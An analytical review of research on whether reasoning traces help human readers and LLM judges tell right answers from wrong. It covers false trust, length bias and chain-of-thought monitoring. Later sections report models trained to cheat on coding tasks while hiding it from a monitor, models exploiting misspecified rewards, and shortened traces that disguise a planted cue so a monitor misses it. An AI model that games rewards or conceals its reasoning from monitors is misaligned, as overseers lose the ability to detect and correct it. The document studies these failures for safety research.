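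### Exam answers with and without a trace

Moral verdicts are a matter of opinion, and participants could judge them without reading the trace. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, wanted a task that required people to read the reasoning. They used mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering institutes, and recruited high school graduates, who could follow a solution but would rarely be able to produce one.

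Each participant saw eight problems with answers from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model whose raw traces are public. Four of the answers were wrong. Participants judged whether each answer was correct and earned an extra $0.25 for every correct judgment.

The researchers divided participants into five groups of 25. One group saw only the answers, and another saw the full traces as well. A third saw a short summary of each trace, like those many commercial products display. The fourth read an explanation that argued for the answer, and the fifth read arguments for and against it. Another model wrote the explanations for the last two groups after the answers were produced. All the main results concern whether participants accepted an answer.

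| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

In Palod and colleagues' study, people who saw traces accepted right answers 14.6 points more often, but accepted practically the same share of wrong ones (the d′ and c values are calculated from these rates). This doesn't fit well with the paper's conclusion that traces are "persuasive but not informative", meaning that they lead people to accept more answers whether or not the answers are correct. If that were so, people who saw traces should have accepted more wrong answers too.

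On the two signal detection measures, people who saw a trace were better at telling right answers from wrong, but also readier to accept an answer. Greater sensitivity alone would have lowered their acceptance of wrong answers, but in this experiment the greater leniency seems to have cancelled that out. The traces may therefore have persuaded people to some extent, as well as helping them judge the answers.

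The researchers' main measure, false trust, supports the same conclusion. It is the share of accepted answers that were wrong, and it was 41.9% for people who saw traces and 47.3% for people who saw only answers, the highest of any group. Palod and colleagues explain the higher figure by noting that people who know little about the subject have no basis for judging an answer shown alone. That is presumably true, but it implies that the traces helped people judge the answers.

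The groups were small, with each percentage in the table based on about 100 judgments, so the difference between two percentages has a standard error of about 7 points. The rise in accepted right answers is roughly twice that. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because each person judged several answers, including four wrong ones, and those judgments were not independent. A larger study could still find that traces raise or lower acceptance of wrong answers.

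The benefit also seems to depend on the reader. Among people who said they could not solve a problem, accuracy was 46.7% with the answer alone and 58.9% with the trace. Among those who said they knew the answer immediately, it was 80.0% with the answer alone and 63.6% with the trace. The second comparison rests on very few judgments, but if it held up, it would mean that a trace can lead people to abandon what they already know.

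A larger experiment gives some support to that worry. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) had 752 people act as hiring managers. Participants made a decision about each candidate, saw a recommendation from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and then decided again. For the last 20 candidates, they also had a rating of personality fit, the most important of the three factors that determined who should be hired. The researchers told participants that the AI did not have this rating.

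Participants who didn't see the AI's reasoning agreed with the AI in 77.3% of their final decisions about these candidates. Among those who did, agreement was 81.3% or 81.7%, depending on how much of the reasoning they saw. The extra rating improved accuracy by 18.2 percentage points in the group without reasoning, but by only 16.2 and 15.0 points in the two groups that saw it. Nothing in the reasoning could make up for the missing rating, so the additional agreement looks like leniency. The effect was small, and participants in every group still relied on the AI less once they knew more than it did.

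### Arguments on both sides

People who read arguments for and against an answer accepted 46.9% of wrong answers, the lowest rate for any format. Palod and colleagues describe this as the only format that genuinely helped people distinguish right answers from wrong. But the drop from 54.2% is 7.3 points, or about one standard error, so it could easily be chance. Summaries also raised acceptance of right answers while lowering acceptance of wrong ones, and the d′ of 0.54 for arguments on both sides is practically the same as the 0.57 for full traces.

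The idea still deserves a larger test because there is a plausible way it could work. In one calculus problem, the case against the correct answer consisted mainly of mistakes somebody might make in such a calculation, such as forgetting a factor of one half. It did not identify any mistake in the solution. A reader who noticed how weak the objections were could take that as evidence for the answer. The method would fail if the model argued equally well against right and wrong answers.

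The table also allows a rough comparison of polished and unpolished reasoning. Raw DeepSeek R1 traces ramble, with phrases like "But wait" and repeated checks, while the one-sided explanations are neat derivations. People accepted 58.0% of wrong answers with a one-sided explanation and 54.0% with a raw trace, but only 51.0% with a summary, even though summaries are also neater than traces. These differences are too small to say whether tidying the text misled anyone, and the three formats also differ in content and length.

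### Readers who found the trace helpful

After each judgment, participants said whether the reasoning had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. People who saw full traces said yes 56.5% of the time. The counts below for that group are calculated from the published percentages.

| Did the trace help? | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 55 of 62 (89%) | 43 of 51 (84%) |
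| No | 20 of 38 (53%) | 11 of 49 (22%) |

People accepted 54.0% of wrong answers overall, but the rate varied greatly with whether they felt they understood the model's reasoning. When they did, they accepted nearly every answer, right or wrong. When they did not, they rejected most of the wrong answers but also almost half of the right ones, and their judgments were more accurate overall (66.7% against 55.8%).

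Participants judged the answer first and rated the trace afterwards, so we can't tell from the ratings whether a feeling of understanding causes people to accept wrong answers. Someone who had just accepted an answer may have been inclined to call its trace helpful, and someone who had spotted a mistake would have had good reason not to. An experiment could separate these possibilities by asking about the trace before revealing the answer, or by changing how easy the same trace is to follow.

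This question is also the only one in the study that touches on faithfulness. Of the explanations that argued for an answer, people said that 83.0% helped them understand how the model, DeepSeek R1, had reached it. But a different model, DeepSeek V3, had written those explanations from the question and the answer alone, with instructions to explain why the answer was correct. People still rated them well above the traces that R1 had produced on the way to its answers.

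Participants may have taken the question to mean whether the solution made sense. Even so, this result comes closer to showing that readers overrate faithfulness than anything in the experiment by Park and colleagues. A clear argument for an answer apparently strikes readers as an account of where the answer came from.

### Can readers tell which steps mattered?

A reader of the polished train trace would probably say that the answer depends on the division. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested this kind of belief using traces from DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-32B on simple school mathematics problems. They deleted one earlier sentence at a time, kept everything else, and had the model write the next sentence again. If the meaning of that next sentence changed, they counted the deleted sentence as a cause.

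They then gave 80 people with university degrees 50 multiple-choice questions. Each question showed a trace up to a target sentence and marked four earlier sentences. Participants had to pick the only one of the four whose deletion would change the target. As a hint, they also saw how the target would begin after the deletion.

Participants chose correctly 29% of the time, where guessing would give 25%, and nobody reached 50%. People who spent longer on a question did no better, and neither did those with a technical background or experience of reading traces. On half of the questions, at least 50% of participants chose the same answer, which suggests that they often shared a clear idea of how the reasoning fit together, but that answer was correct on only 40% of those questions.

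These numbers look worse than they are because the test can count a filler sentence as the correct answer. In one example, a trace works out how far a man runs each week, and the target is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct choice was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," although the earlier sentence that gives the length of a sprint would be a natural choice. Deleting that earlier sentence presumably made no difference because the model could still read the length in the problem, whereas deleting the filler changed how the model phrased its next sentence.

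People in such a case look for the step that supports the target, but the test counts only the step that triggered it as correct. This may be why they scored below chance on the Qwen traces (20.9%) and above it on the DeepSeek ones (37.8%). The result shows that readers can't predict how later parts of a model's text depend on earlier ones. But Levy and colleagues measured only the effect on the next sentence, so it doesn't show that readers misjudge which steps affect the final answer.

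Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the effect on the answer. They had a model continue its own trace 50 times from the point just before a step and 50 times from the point just after it. The importance of the step, which they call its advantage, is the difference between two probabilities:

advantage = P(same final answer | text up to and including the step) − P(same final answer | text before the step)

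In one geometry trace, two steps begin with "Alternatively, maybe" and raise the possibility of a mistake, so a reader would have little reason to treat them differently. The first had no effect on the answer, while the second uncovered a sign error and raised the probability of the final answer from about 52% to about 94%. In one small model, only 1.8% of steps clearly moved the probability by more than ten points.

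Du and colleagues trained models to pick out the important steps in a trace from its text, but did not test people. When a trace ended in a wrong answer, 55% to 60% of the steps that the trained models ranked highest were important, which is close to the best score that the noisy measurements allow. When it ended in a right answer, only 8% to 16% were, although the measurements would have allowed about 72%. Part of the success with wrong answers may come from an easy cue, since the small model often settled on its wrong answer in the same step that stated it. If people are like the trained models, they will find it easier to see where a trace went wrong than what made it succeed.

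Much of a trace may have no influence on the answer. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* that models often settle on an answer in a single step, well before the trace ends, and that later steps leave its probability unchanged. They could cut traces by up to 55% with little loss of performance. A closing check like the one in the polished train trace could fall in this later part, where it would reassure the reader but could not change the answer.

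None of these studies varied how confident the text sounded, but one experiment with AI readers suggests that confidence matters. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), researchers trained models to explain their own unusual behaviour, then gave the explanations to five other models, which had to predict how the behaviour would change if the prompt were different. A faithful explanation should make such predictions easier. Explanations from the untrained models did not affect the readers' accuracy. The trained models made confident, specific claims about what would have changed their behaviour, and these claims were often wrong. Their explanations helped the weaker readers somewhat, but the stronger readers predicted worse with them than with no explanation.

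## Do longer or more structured traces mislead readers or inform them?

Long before language models, psychologists studied whether a longer list of arguments persuades people because of its content or just its length. In *The effects of involvement on responses to argument quantity and quality*, Petty and Cacioppo (1984) gave students three or nine arguments, either all strong or all weak, for a new exam that final-year students would have to pass. Some students read that the exam might start soon enough to affect them, and others read that it was years away.

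Students the exam would not affect agreed more after nine arguments than after three, even when the arguments were weak. Students it would affect agreed more only when the extra arguments were strong. Petty and Cacioppo proposed that people with little at stake treat the number of arguments as a cue, while people with more at stake think about each one.

By this account, length alone could sway a traveller who glances at a trace, while an auditor with a reason to look for mistakes should respond to the content. But the auditor can do that only if they can tell a strong step from a weak one, which motivation doesn't guarantee.

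### Longer explanations and confidence in an answer

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested readers who mostly lacked that ability. They showed 301 people questions with a model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. Each person judged 40 answers. The models chose an answer first and explained it afterwards, so the explanations are justifications, not reasoning traces. The ratings measure how far people accepted the answer, not whether they believed the explanation was faithful.

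The researchers compared people's confidence with the model's own, which they took from the probabilities the model assigned to possible answers. They used two measures. Calibration error shows how far confidence is from actual accuracy. To compute it, they sorted ratings into bins of similar confidence and averaged the mismatch:

calibration error = sum over bins of (share of ratings in the bin) × |average confidence − accuracy|

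Discrimination, or AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The calibration and discrimination gaps are the differences between people and the model on these measures.

| Model | Calibration error, model | Calibration error, people | AUC, model | AUC, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
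| GPT-3.5 | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.781 | 0.593 |

People were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, although the models' probabilities contained much more information about which were right. People were also overconfident on the multiple-choice questions, which GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered. All three models are old, so the size of the gaps may be different for current models.

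In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanation and how sure it sounded. For GPT-3.5, a typical long explanation had 115 words and a short one 34. A third version gave no reasons and had about nine words ("I am sure that the answer is [A]"). Readers' confidence rose with each increase in length, but their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones did not. The average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no reasons, and the data were about four times as likely under "no difference" as under a difference.

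In signal detection terms, length shifted the criterion but left sensitivity about the same. If ratings follow normal distributions with equal spread, d′ is √2 × z(AUC), which is close to zero for both the long explanations (0.14) and the bare answers (0.25).

Steyvers and colleagues suggest that people processed the explanations shallowly and used length as a cue, and they cite Petty and Cacioppo's experiment as a precedent. That may be right, but the participants also had little relevant knowledge, so they would have had trouble evaluating the explanations even if they had read them carefully. On the multiple-choice questions, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

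The experiment may also understate what a long explanation can convey. The researchers assigned the tone regardless of the model's confidence, so a model with the right answer sometimes had to argue that it was unsure. One such explanation included a doubt about whether two carts stuck together would move in the same direction. A longer text has more room for these artificial doubts. When the researchers kept only the ratings for which the tone matched the model's confidence, AUC rose to between 0.65 and 0.69.

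Readers with relevant schooling may get more from extra text, as the high school graduates seem to have done with full traces in Palod and colleagues' exam study. Those traces were also the model's actual working, not a justification written afterwards.

### Plain steps and planned solutions

Developers can also change how a trace is organised. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) compared six formats with 50 participants recruited from university classes. GPT-5 solved arithmetic, factual and logic problems in each format, and the researchers planted a single error, either a wrong calculation or a false premise, in some of the solutions. Participants had to say which step, if any, was wrong, which tests whether people notice failures of validity and groundedness. The researchers explicitly set faithfulness aside.

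| Format | Votes for most helpful | Flawed traces flagged | Clean traces flagged | Error placed in the right step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 3 | 25 of 26 | 3 of 24 | 15 of 25 |
| Plain step-by-step | 11 | 22 of 24 | 2 of 26 | 21 of 22 |
| Several traces and a majority vote | 0 | 43 of 46 | 13 of 104 | 30 of 41 |
| Plan first, then solution | 13 | 23 of 24 | 5 of 26 | 12 of 21 |
| Series of sub-questions | 11 | 24 of 26 | 5 of 24 | 19 of 21 |
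| Template from earlier problems | 7 | 26 of 27 | 4 of 23 | 12 of 23 |

Readers of plain step-by-step traces located 95.5% of the errors they noticed and wrongly flagged 7.7% of error-free traces. Readers of plan-first traces, the format that received the most votes, located 57.1% of the errors they noticed and wrongly flagged 19.2% of error-free traces. Lim and colleagues conclude that people prefer formats that serve them less well.

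The numbers behind this conclusion are small. The false alarm rates were two traces out of 26 and five out of 26, a gap that chance could easily produce. The preference was 13 votes to 11. The difference in locating errors is much larger. By an exact test, chance alone would produce a difference that large about once in 250 tries, though this doesn't account for there being six formats to compare.

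Structure alone doesn't seem to make errors harder to locate. Readers of the sub-question format, which is at least as structured as a plan, located 19 of 21 errors, nearly as many as readers of plain steps. A plan may make an error harder to locate if a false premise appears in both the plan and the solution, because a reader could reasonably point to either place. Participants also had some sense of which formats worked. When asked which made it easiest to see where reasoning went wrong, they gave sub-questions 13 votes, plain steps 10 and the plan-first format 5.

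Readers noticed at least 92% of the errors in every format, so layout affected where readers located an error more than whether they noticed it. These rates are far higher than those in Park and colleagues' study of moral verdicts. The task was probably easier, because the traces averaged about four steps, the planted errors were visible in the text, and each participant could compare the same problem in all six formats, some flawed and some clean.

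The researchers used only the 27 of 140 candidate problems that GPT-5 had answered correctly in every format. This keeps the comparison fair but leaves open whether a neat plan makes people more willing to accept a wrong answer that the model reached by itself. The formats also differed in length and wording, so we can't attribute the results to layout alone.

### Length bias in LLM judges

Research on LLM judges has mostly measured which of two answers a judge prefers, and seldom how judges rate reasoning traces. A judge that often picks the longer answer isn't necessarily biased, because the longer answer may be better. Researchers therefore need a measure of quality that doesn't depend on the judge.

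Human preferences are one such standard. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) collected human judgments on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages and gave the same pairs to 12 judge models. Ten of the judges favoured longer answers more often than the human annotators did. But people may also have a length bias, as the ratings in Steyvers and colleagues' study suggest, so this comparison shows only how much the judges' bias exceeds that of the annotators.

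In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) paired 50 answers with versions about 2.8 times as long that added nothing, so an unbiased judge should call each pair a tie. The score below is the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the longer answer minus the share in which it preferred the shorter one.

| Judge | Preference for the padded answer |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
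| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 |

With 50 pairs, the standard error of each score is at most about 0.14, so Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o may have no preference either way. Length bias therefore seems to affect only some judges. Most of these judges had an even stronger preference for formatted text over plain prose. Soumik also cut the ends off 25 answers, and all five judges, including those that liked padding, preferred the complete version in at least 88% of pairs.

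A third method uses pairs with a known better answer. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) defines length bias as a judge's accuracy when the better answer is longer minus its accuracy when the better answer is shorter. A judge that is right 80% of the time in the first case and 60% in the second has a bias of 20 points. *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (2026) describes a similar test for traces, which pairs correct short traces with incorrect long ones and correct long traces with incorrect short ones. In its hardest cases, the judge must choose between a bare correct answer and a detailed trace that leads to a wrong one.

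Length can also make judging harder without biasing it, because judges have more to check, though the extra text sometimes gives them useful evidence. On three of the six datasets in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), four strong judges generally became less accurate as outputs got longer. On another, some of them became more accurate.

### Correcting scores for length

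If a judge favours long answers, a developer can raise a model's score by making it wordier. Dubois and colleagues (2024) proposed a statistical correction called the length-controlled win rate. In simplified form, it fits a model of the judge's choices:

P(judge prefers the new model's answer) = σ(a + b × Δ)

Here Δ is the difference in length between the two answers, b is how strongly length affects the judge, and a is the preference that remains when the lengths are equal. The function σ turns any number into a probability. After estimating a and b from many comparisons, the analyst sets Δ to zero and reports the predicted win rate.

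If a is 0.1, b is 0.4, and the new model's answer is one unit longer, the judge prefers that answer with probability σ(0.5), or 62%. At equal length, the probability would be σ(0.1), or 52%, so most of the new model's apparent advantage comes from writing more.

A simpler check is to compare only answers of similar length. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports this for a medical language model that two LLM judges compared with a rival. Both judges slightly preferred longer answers, with a correlation of about 0.13 between preference and relative length. Counting only pairs within 20% of each other in length lowered the model's win rate from 58.8% to 56.9% with one judge, and from 52.8% to 48.1% with the other. These changes are small, but the second puts the model slightly behind its rival.

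Both methods treat the effect of length as an error to remove, which is wrong if longer answers are better because they are more complete. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) shows that a correlation between length and score need not mean bias. Six model configurations from two families answered 24 open-ended exam questions, and LLM judges graded the answers against a rubric, which for most questions included the official answer. Among answers to the same question, length and score correlated at 0.6 to 0.7. But Lin did not find that configurations that wrote longer answers scored higher, and found no evidence that judges with a rubric prefer longer answers. If the longer answers to a question scored better because they met more of the rubric, a correction for length would have penalised them unfairly.

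These corrections also apply to averages over many comparisons. A monitor deciding whether to accept a single trace can't subtract the effect of length in the same way, because the additional text could be padding or evidence.

### Longer traces and hidden influences

Research on monitoring is more favourable to long traces. OpenAI found that monitors generally do better when models write more. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) used high reasoning effort partly for this reason, and partly because other work had found that models have more difficulty controlling what a long trace contains. The position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warned that penalising length in training might lead a model to skip important steps.

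Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, tested that warning. They used three methods to train three models to reason more briefly, and planted influences in the prompts. An LLM monitor read only the trace and judged whether the influence had changed the answer. This tests faithfulness, since the monitor looks for what changed the answer and not for mistakes. The score, g-mean², multiplies the share of influenced answers that the monitor catches by the share of uninfluenced ones that it correctly leaves alone, with some adjustments, so it is high only if the monitor does well on both.

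When the influence was the user's opinion, traces up to 70% shorter were almost as easy to monitor, and no model's score fell by more than 0.08. The models usually mentioned the user's views, which took only a sentence. But when the influence was a misleading line in a medical question, such as "Most of your colleagues believe that A is the correct answer", the tightest length limit lowered the score by more than 0.2 in all three models, in one case from 0.87 to 0.62.

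These losses depended more on how much training had shortened a model's traces, relative to their original length, than on how many words the traces contained. One model scored 0.49 even though its traces were longer than those of a model that scored 0.83. This fits Young's finding that trace length had no consistent relation to faithfulness across 12 models.

Some shortened traces no longer mentioned the colleagues. Others still mentioned them but presented their opinion as agreement with a conclusion that the model supposedly reached by itself, as in "Colleagues correctly identify osteosarcoma (C) as the adverse effect". In one model, such cases rose from 11% to 37% of the answers that followed the cue. In the train example, a trace like this would do the false division and add that the note confirms the result. A monitor that searched only for a mention of the note would pass it.

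### Length and completeness

If longer traces help monitors because they contain more of the reasoning, then completeness should matter more than length. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes legibility, whether a person can follow a trace, from coverage, whether it contains all the reasoning the model needed for its output. *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* (2025) measures something close to coverage but calls it "verbosity". Because it scores whether a trace lists every factor needed to solve the task, a high verbosity score is not evidence that wordiness helps.

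Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, tested length and information separately. They first trained a small model to cheat on programming tasks while hiding this from a monitor. Its traces averaged 53 tokens, and the monitor caught 1.4% of the cheating. They then retrained the model in two ways. One method rewarded every additional token in the trace. The other rewarded traces that made the output easier to predict than it was from the prompt alone, and limited how much the model's behaviour could change.

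| Training | Average trace length (tokens) | Cheating caught | Honest work flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 53 | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Reward for length | 233 | 3.9% | 3.0% |
| Reward for informative traces | 237 | 37.4% | 3.9% |

Making the traces more than four times as long barely helped the monitor, while traces of the same length with more information let it catch over a third of the cheating. The comparison is imperfect because the two models also cheated at different rates (64% and 27%) and the remaining cases may have differed in difficulty, but these differences seem unlikely to explain a gap this large.

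Length did help in another experiment by Anwar and colleagues. They trained a large open-weight model to shorten its reasoning, and an LLM judge's combined score for coverage and legibility on hard science questions fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. Rewarding length remedied this about as well as rewarding information did. A plausible reason is that this model had only learned to be brief, so when it wrote more, it included more of its reasoning. The cheating model had learned to conceal something, and it could write more without revealing it.

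A more capable monitor can't make up for information missing from the trace. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability (2026)* describes models that learned to exploit badly designed rewards. A monitor correctly flagged some of them when their traces stayed verbose and included a draft of the final output. Replacing a weak monitor with a much stronger one raised g-mean² by only about 0.1 on average. On a task where the traces rarely mentioned what the model was exploiting, the stronger monitor caught no more cases.

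### Added evidence and apparent effort

Length misled readers in some studies and helped monitors in others, but the extra words in the two groups of studies contained different things. In the study by Steyvers and colleagues, the models wrote explanations to support answers they had already chosen, so a longer explanation was mainly a longer argument for the answer. A trace comes before the answer, so a longer one may contain more of the reasoning that led to it. It may also contain rationalisation, in which case it has the same weakness as a justification written afterwards.

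The readers also had different tasks. A monitor looking for a hidden influence needs only one revealing sentence, and each additional sentence is another chance to find it. Someone who has to judge whether an answer is right, but can't check the steps, relies on an overall impression, and a long text gives the impression of effort. Adding the sentence "The colleague's note gives 16:55" to the train trace would tell the auditor something important. Another restatement of the division would tell the auditor nothing, but it might still reassure the traveller.

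Both effects can occur in the same monitor. The invented monitor from earlier accepted 70% of good traces and 30% of bad ones, with a d′ of 1.05 and a neutral criterion. Suppose that longer traces give it better evidence, which raises d′ to 1.5, but also make it more lenient, which moves the criterion to −0.5. It would then accept 89% of good traces and 40% of bad ones. It would be better at telling them apart but would also accept more bad traces. An experimenter who reported only d′ would therefore recommend longer traces, even though the false acceptance rate alone would be a reason to advise against them.

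To measure the two effects separately, an experimenter would have to lengthen the same traces in two ways, once with sentences that reveal something about how the model reached its answer and once with sentences that only repeat the trace. Soumik's padded and truncated answers come close to this design for LLM judges, but they test which answer a judge prefers. The studies of length and layout with human readers described here did not measure judgments of faithfulness.

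## Do LLM judges accept more wrong answers when they can read the reasoning?

In Palod and colleagues' exam study, people who saw full traces accepted more right answers and about as many wrong ones. Researchers have run much the same test on LLM judges, which assess each answer once on its own and once with its reasoning trace. Nearly all of this evidence concerns whether the judge accepts the answer, rather than whether it considers the trace faithful.

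### Ten judges with and without the trace

In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) had four models answer questions and ten models judge the answers. The answering models were three sizes of Qwen3, Alibaba's open-weight family, and the larger DeepSeek-V3.1. They were given 500 questions from each of four datasets: Natural Questions (short factual questions), HotpotQA (factual questions that require combining several facts), GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and MATH500 (competition mathematics problems).

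A judge had to reply only "certain" if it was sure the answer was correct and "uncertain" otherwise, so it could not reason before its verdict. Tu and colleagues attribute this restriction to computing costs. They count "uncertain" as a rejection, though a judge might give that reply for an answer it thought was probably right.

The paper's "overconfidence" figure is the share of all answers that were wrong but that the judge accepted. The false acceptance rate is that figure divided by the share of answers that were wrong. On Natural Questions, Qwen3-8B answered 23.2% of the questions correctly, so 76.8% of its answers were wrong. When Qwen3-8B judged its own answers, its overconfidence rose from 38.2% without the trace to 65.8% with it. Dividing both by 76.8% gives false acceptance rates of 50% and 86%. The table gives these rates and d′ for all ten judges.

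| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, without → with trace | Right answers rejected, without → with trace | d′, without → with trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% → 86% | 16% → 4% | 1.02 → 0.65 |
| Qwen3-14B | 50% → 81% | 16% → 6% | 1.01 → 0.67 |
| Qwen3-32B | 75% → 80% | 5% → 6% | 0.96 → 0.69 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77% → 92% | 10% → 3% | 0.53 → 0.40 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 58% → 74% | 6% → 6% | 1.35 → 0.89 |
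| GLM-4-32B | 61% → 83% | 3% → 1% | 1.53 → 1.41 |
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | 19% → 57% | 25% → 15% | 1.54 → 0.87 |
| GPT-4o | 30% → 29% | 11% → 17% | 1.73 → 1.51 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% → 23% | 9% → 25% | 1.49 → 1.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% → 8% | 9% → 44% | 1.88 → 1.59 |

Tu and colleagues call the last three judges strong and the other seven weak, based on their size and their own accuracy on such questions. All the weak judges accepted more wrong answers when they could read the trace. The strong judges accepted fewer, although GPT-4o hardly changed.

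One of the wrong answers shows what the weak judges were reading. Qwen3-8B was asked who the girl is in the music video for Green Day's "21 Guns" and answered Amanda Kessel (the reference answer is Lisa Stelly). Its trace assigns the song to the wrong album, describes Kessel as a fan with a connection to the band, and then introduces a check that only repeats that she was a fan who appeared in the video. Like the closing check in the polished train trace, this one adds no evidence, but everything after the initial mistake is consistent.

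Tu and colleagues conclude that strong judges can partly use reasoning as evidence. Claude's false acceptance rate fell from 29% to 8% when it could read the reasoning, but the share of right answers it rejected rose from 9% to 44%, so the fall doesn't by itself support their conclusion. By d′, none of the ten judges became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Most of the individual falls in d′ are small enough to be chance, since there were only 116 right answers. But the changes in the criterion were large, with weak judges becoming more lenient and two of the strong ones much stricter.

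DeepSeek-V3.1 was also stricter on HotpotQA when it could read the trace. It accepted 7% of wrong answers instead of 16%, but it rejected 68% of right answers instead of 38%. The strong judges' strictness may come partly from their instructions. They were told to say "certain" only when sure, and the doubts and alternatives that a raw trace often includes might make them hesitate.

Even without a trace, Claude accepted 43% of Qwen3-8B's answers on Natural Questions but only 14% of Qwen3-14B's, although Qwen3-14B was right more often. Claude was already so strict with Qwen3-14B's answers that the trace could hardly make it stricter. The difference between weak and strong judges therefore depends somewhat on which answers they judged.

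Qwen3-8B accepted 61.4% of its answers when it judged them immediately after giving them, and 61.7% when it judged the same kind of answer and trace in a separate request. Showing the model that the work was its own therefore seems to have made little difference.

### Accuracy when most answers are right

Even the weak judges scored higher on GSM8K with traces, but Qwen3-8B did so by accepting nearly every answer. It accepted 99.8% of the right answers, up from 76%, and 26 of the 30 wrong ones, up from 12. Its accuracy rose from 75.2% to 94.6%, but a judge that accepted every answer would have scored 94.0%, because 94% of the answers in this set were right.

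Accuracy is an average of performance on right and wrong answers, weighted by how common each is:

accuracy = p × G + (1 − p) × (1 − B)

Here p is the share of answers that are right, and G and B are the shares of right and wrong answers that the judge accepts. When p is 0.94, a one-point rise in G raises the judge's accuracy almost 16 times as much as a one-point rise in B lowers it. With the same G and B but p at 0.5, accuracy would have fallen from 68% to 57%.

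Claude's result on Natural Questions is the reverse case. Claude became stricter, and its accuracy rose from 75.8% to 84.0% because most answers there were wrong. If half the answers had been right, its accuracy would have fallen from 81% to 74%.

Tu and colleagues ran a balanced test themselves, with 70 right and 70 wrong answers to MATH500 problems.

| Judge | Accuracy, without → with trace | Wrong answers accepted (of 70), without → with trace |
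|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 68% → 58% | 37 → 59 |
| Qwen3-14B | 80% → 56% | 24 → 61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53% → 64% | 52 → 49 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 59% → 56% | 58 → 61 |
| GPT-4o | 96% → 90% | 1 → 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64% → 62% | 49 → 38 |

The two Qwen judges got much worse, and only Llama 3.1 8B, one of the weak judges, improved. DeepSeek-V3.1 is in the strong group but passed most of the wrong answers even without a trace. Evidently, a model that is strong on factual questions can't necessarily judge mathematics with a one-word verdict.

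### Traces from a stronger model

The strong judges resisted traces written by Qwen3-8B, a small model. In the paper's appendix, six of the judges read traces by DeepSeek-V3.1 on two of the datasets, and all six judges' pass rates rose. The table shows how often three of the judges accepted wrong answers on Natural Questions, grouped by the model that wrote the answer and the trace.

| Answers and traces by | Qwen3-8B as judge | DeepSeek-V3.1 as judge | GPT-4o as judge |
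|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% → 86% | 45% → 23% | 30% → 29% |
| Qwen3-14B | 51% → 88% | 49% → 50% | 29% → 37% |
| Qwen3-32B | 57% → 91% | 48% → 39% | 32% → 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 23% → 91% | 18% → 94% | 17% → 87% |

Without traces, all three judges were better at rejecting DeepSeek's wrong answers than Qwen's. With traces, two of them accepted nearly all of DeepSeek's wrong answers. Claude did best, but its false acceptance rate still rose from 12% to 63%, and it also rejected more right answers (22%, up from 8%). Its sensitivity (d′), which measures how well it tells right answers from wrong ones, fell from about 2.6 to 0.4, a drop far too large to be chance.

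Tu and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek's traces look plausible and well structured even when the answer is wrong. But they did not measure plausibility, and the traces may differ in other ways, such as how openly doubt is expressed in them. Some of the accepted answers may also have been defensible, since another model graded them against a reference and factual questions sometimes have more than one reasonable answer. Asked when Toyota first came to the United States, Qwen3-8B answered 1958, which it gave as the year the first car was sold there. The reference answer is 1957, which appears in the model's trace as a possible date for the first import. Cases like this could explain a few verdicts but hardly a rise from 17% to 87%.

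If the result holds for other models, a judge's resistance to one model's traces is a poor guide to how it will do with traces from a model that writes better. A developer would have to test a monitor on traces from the model it is meant to watch.

### A model that learned to rationalise

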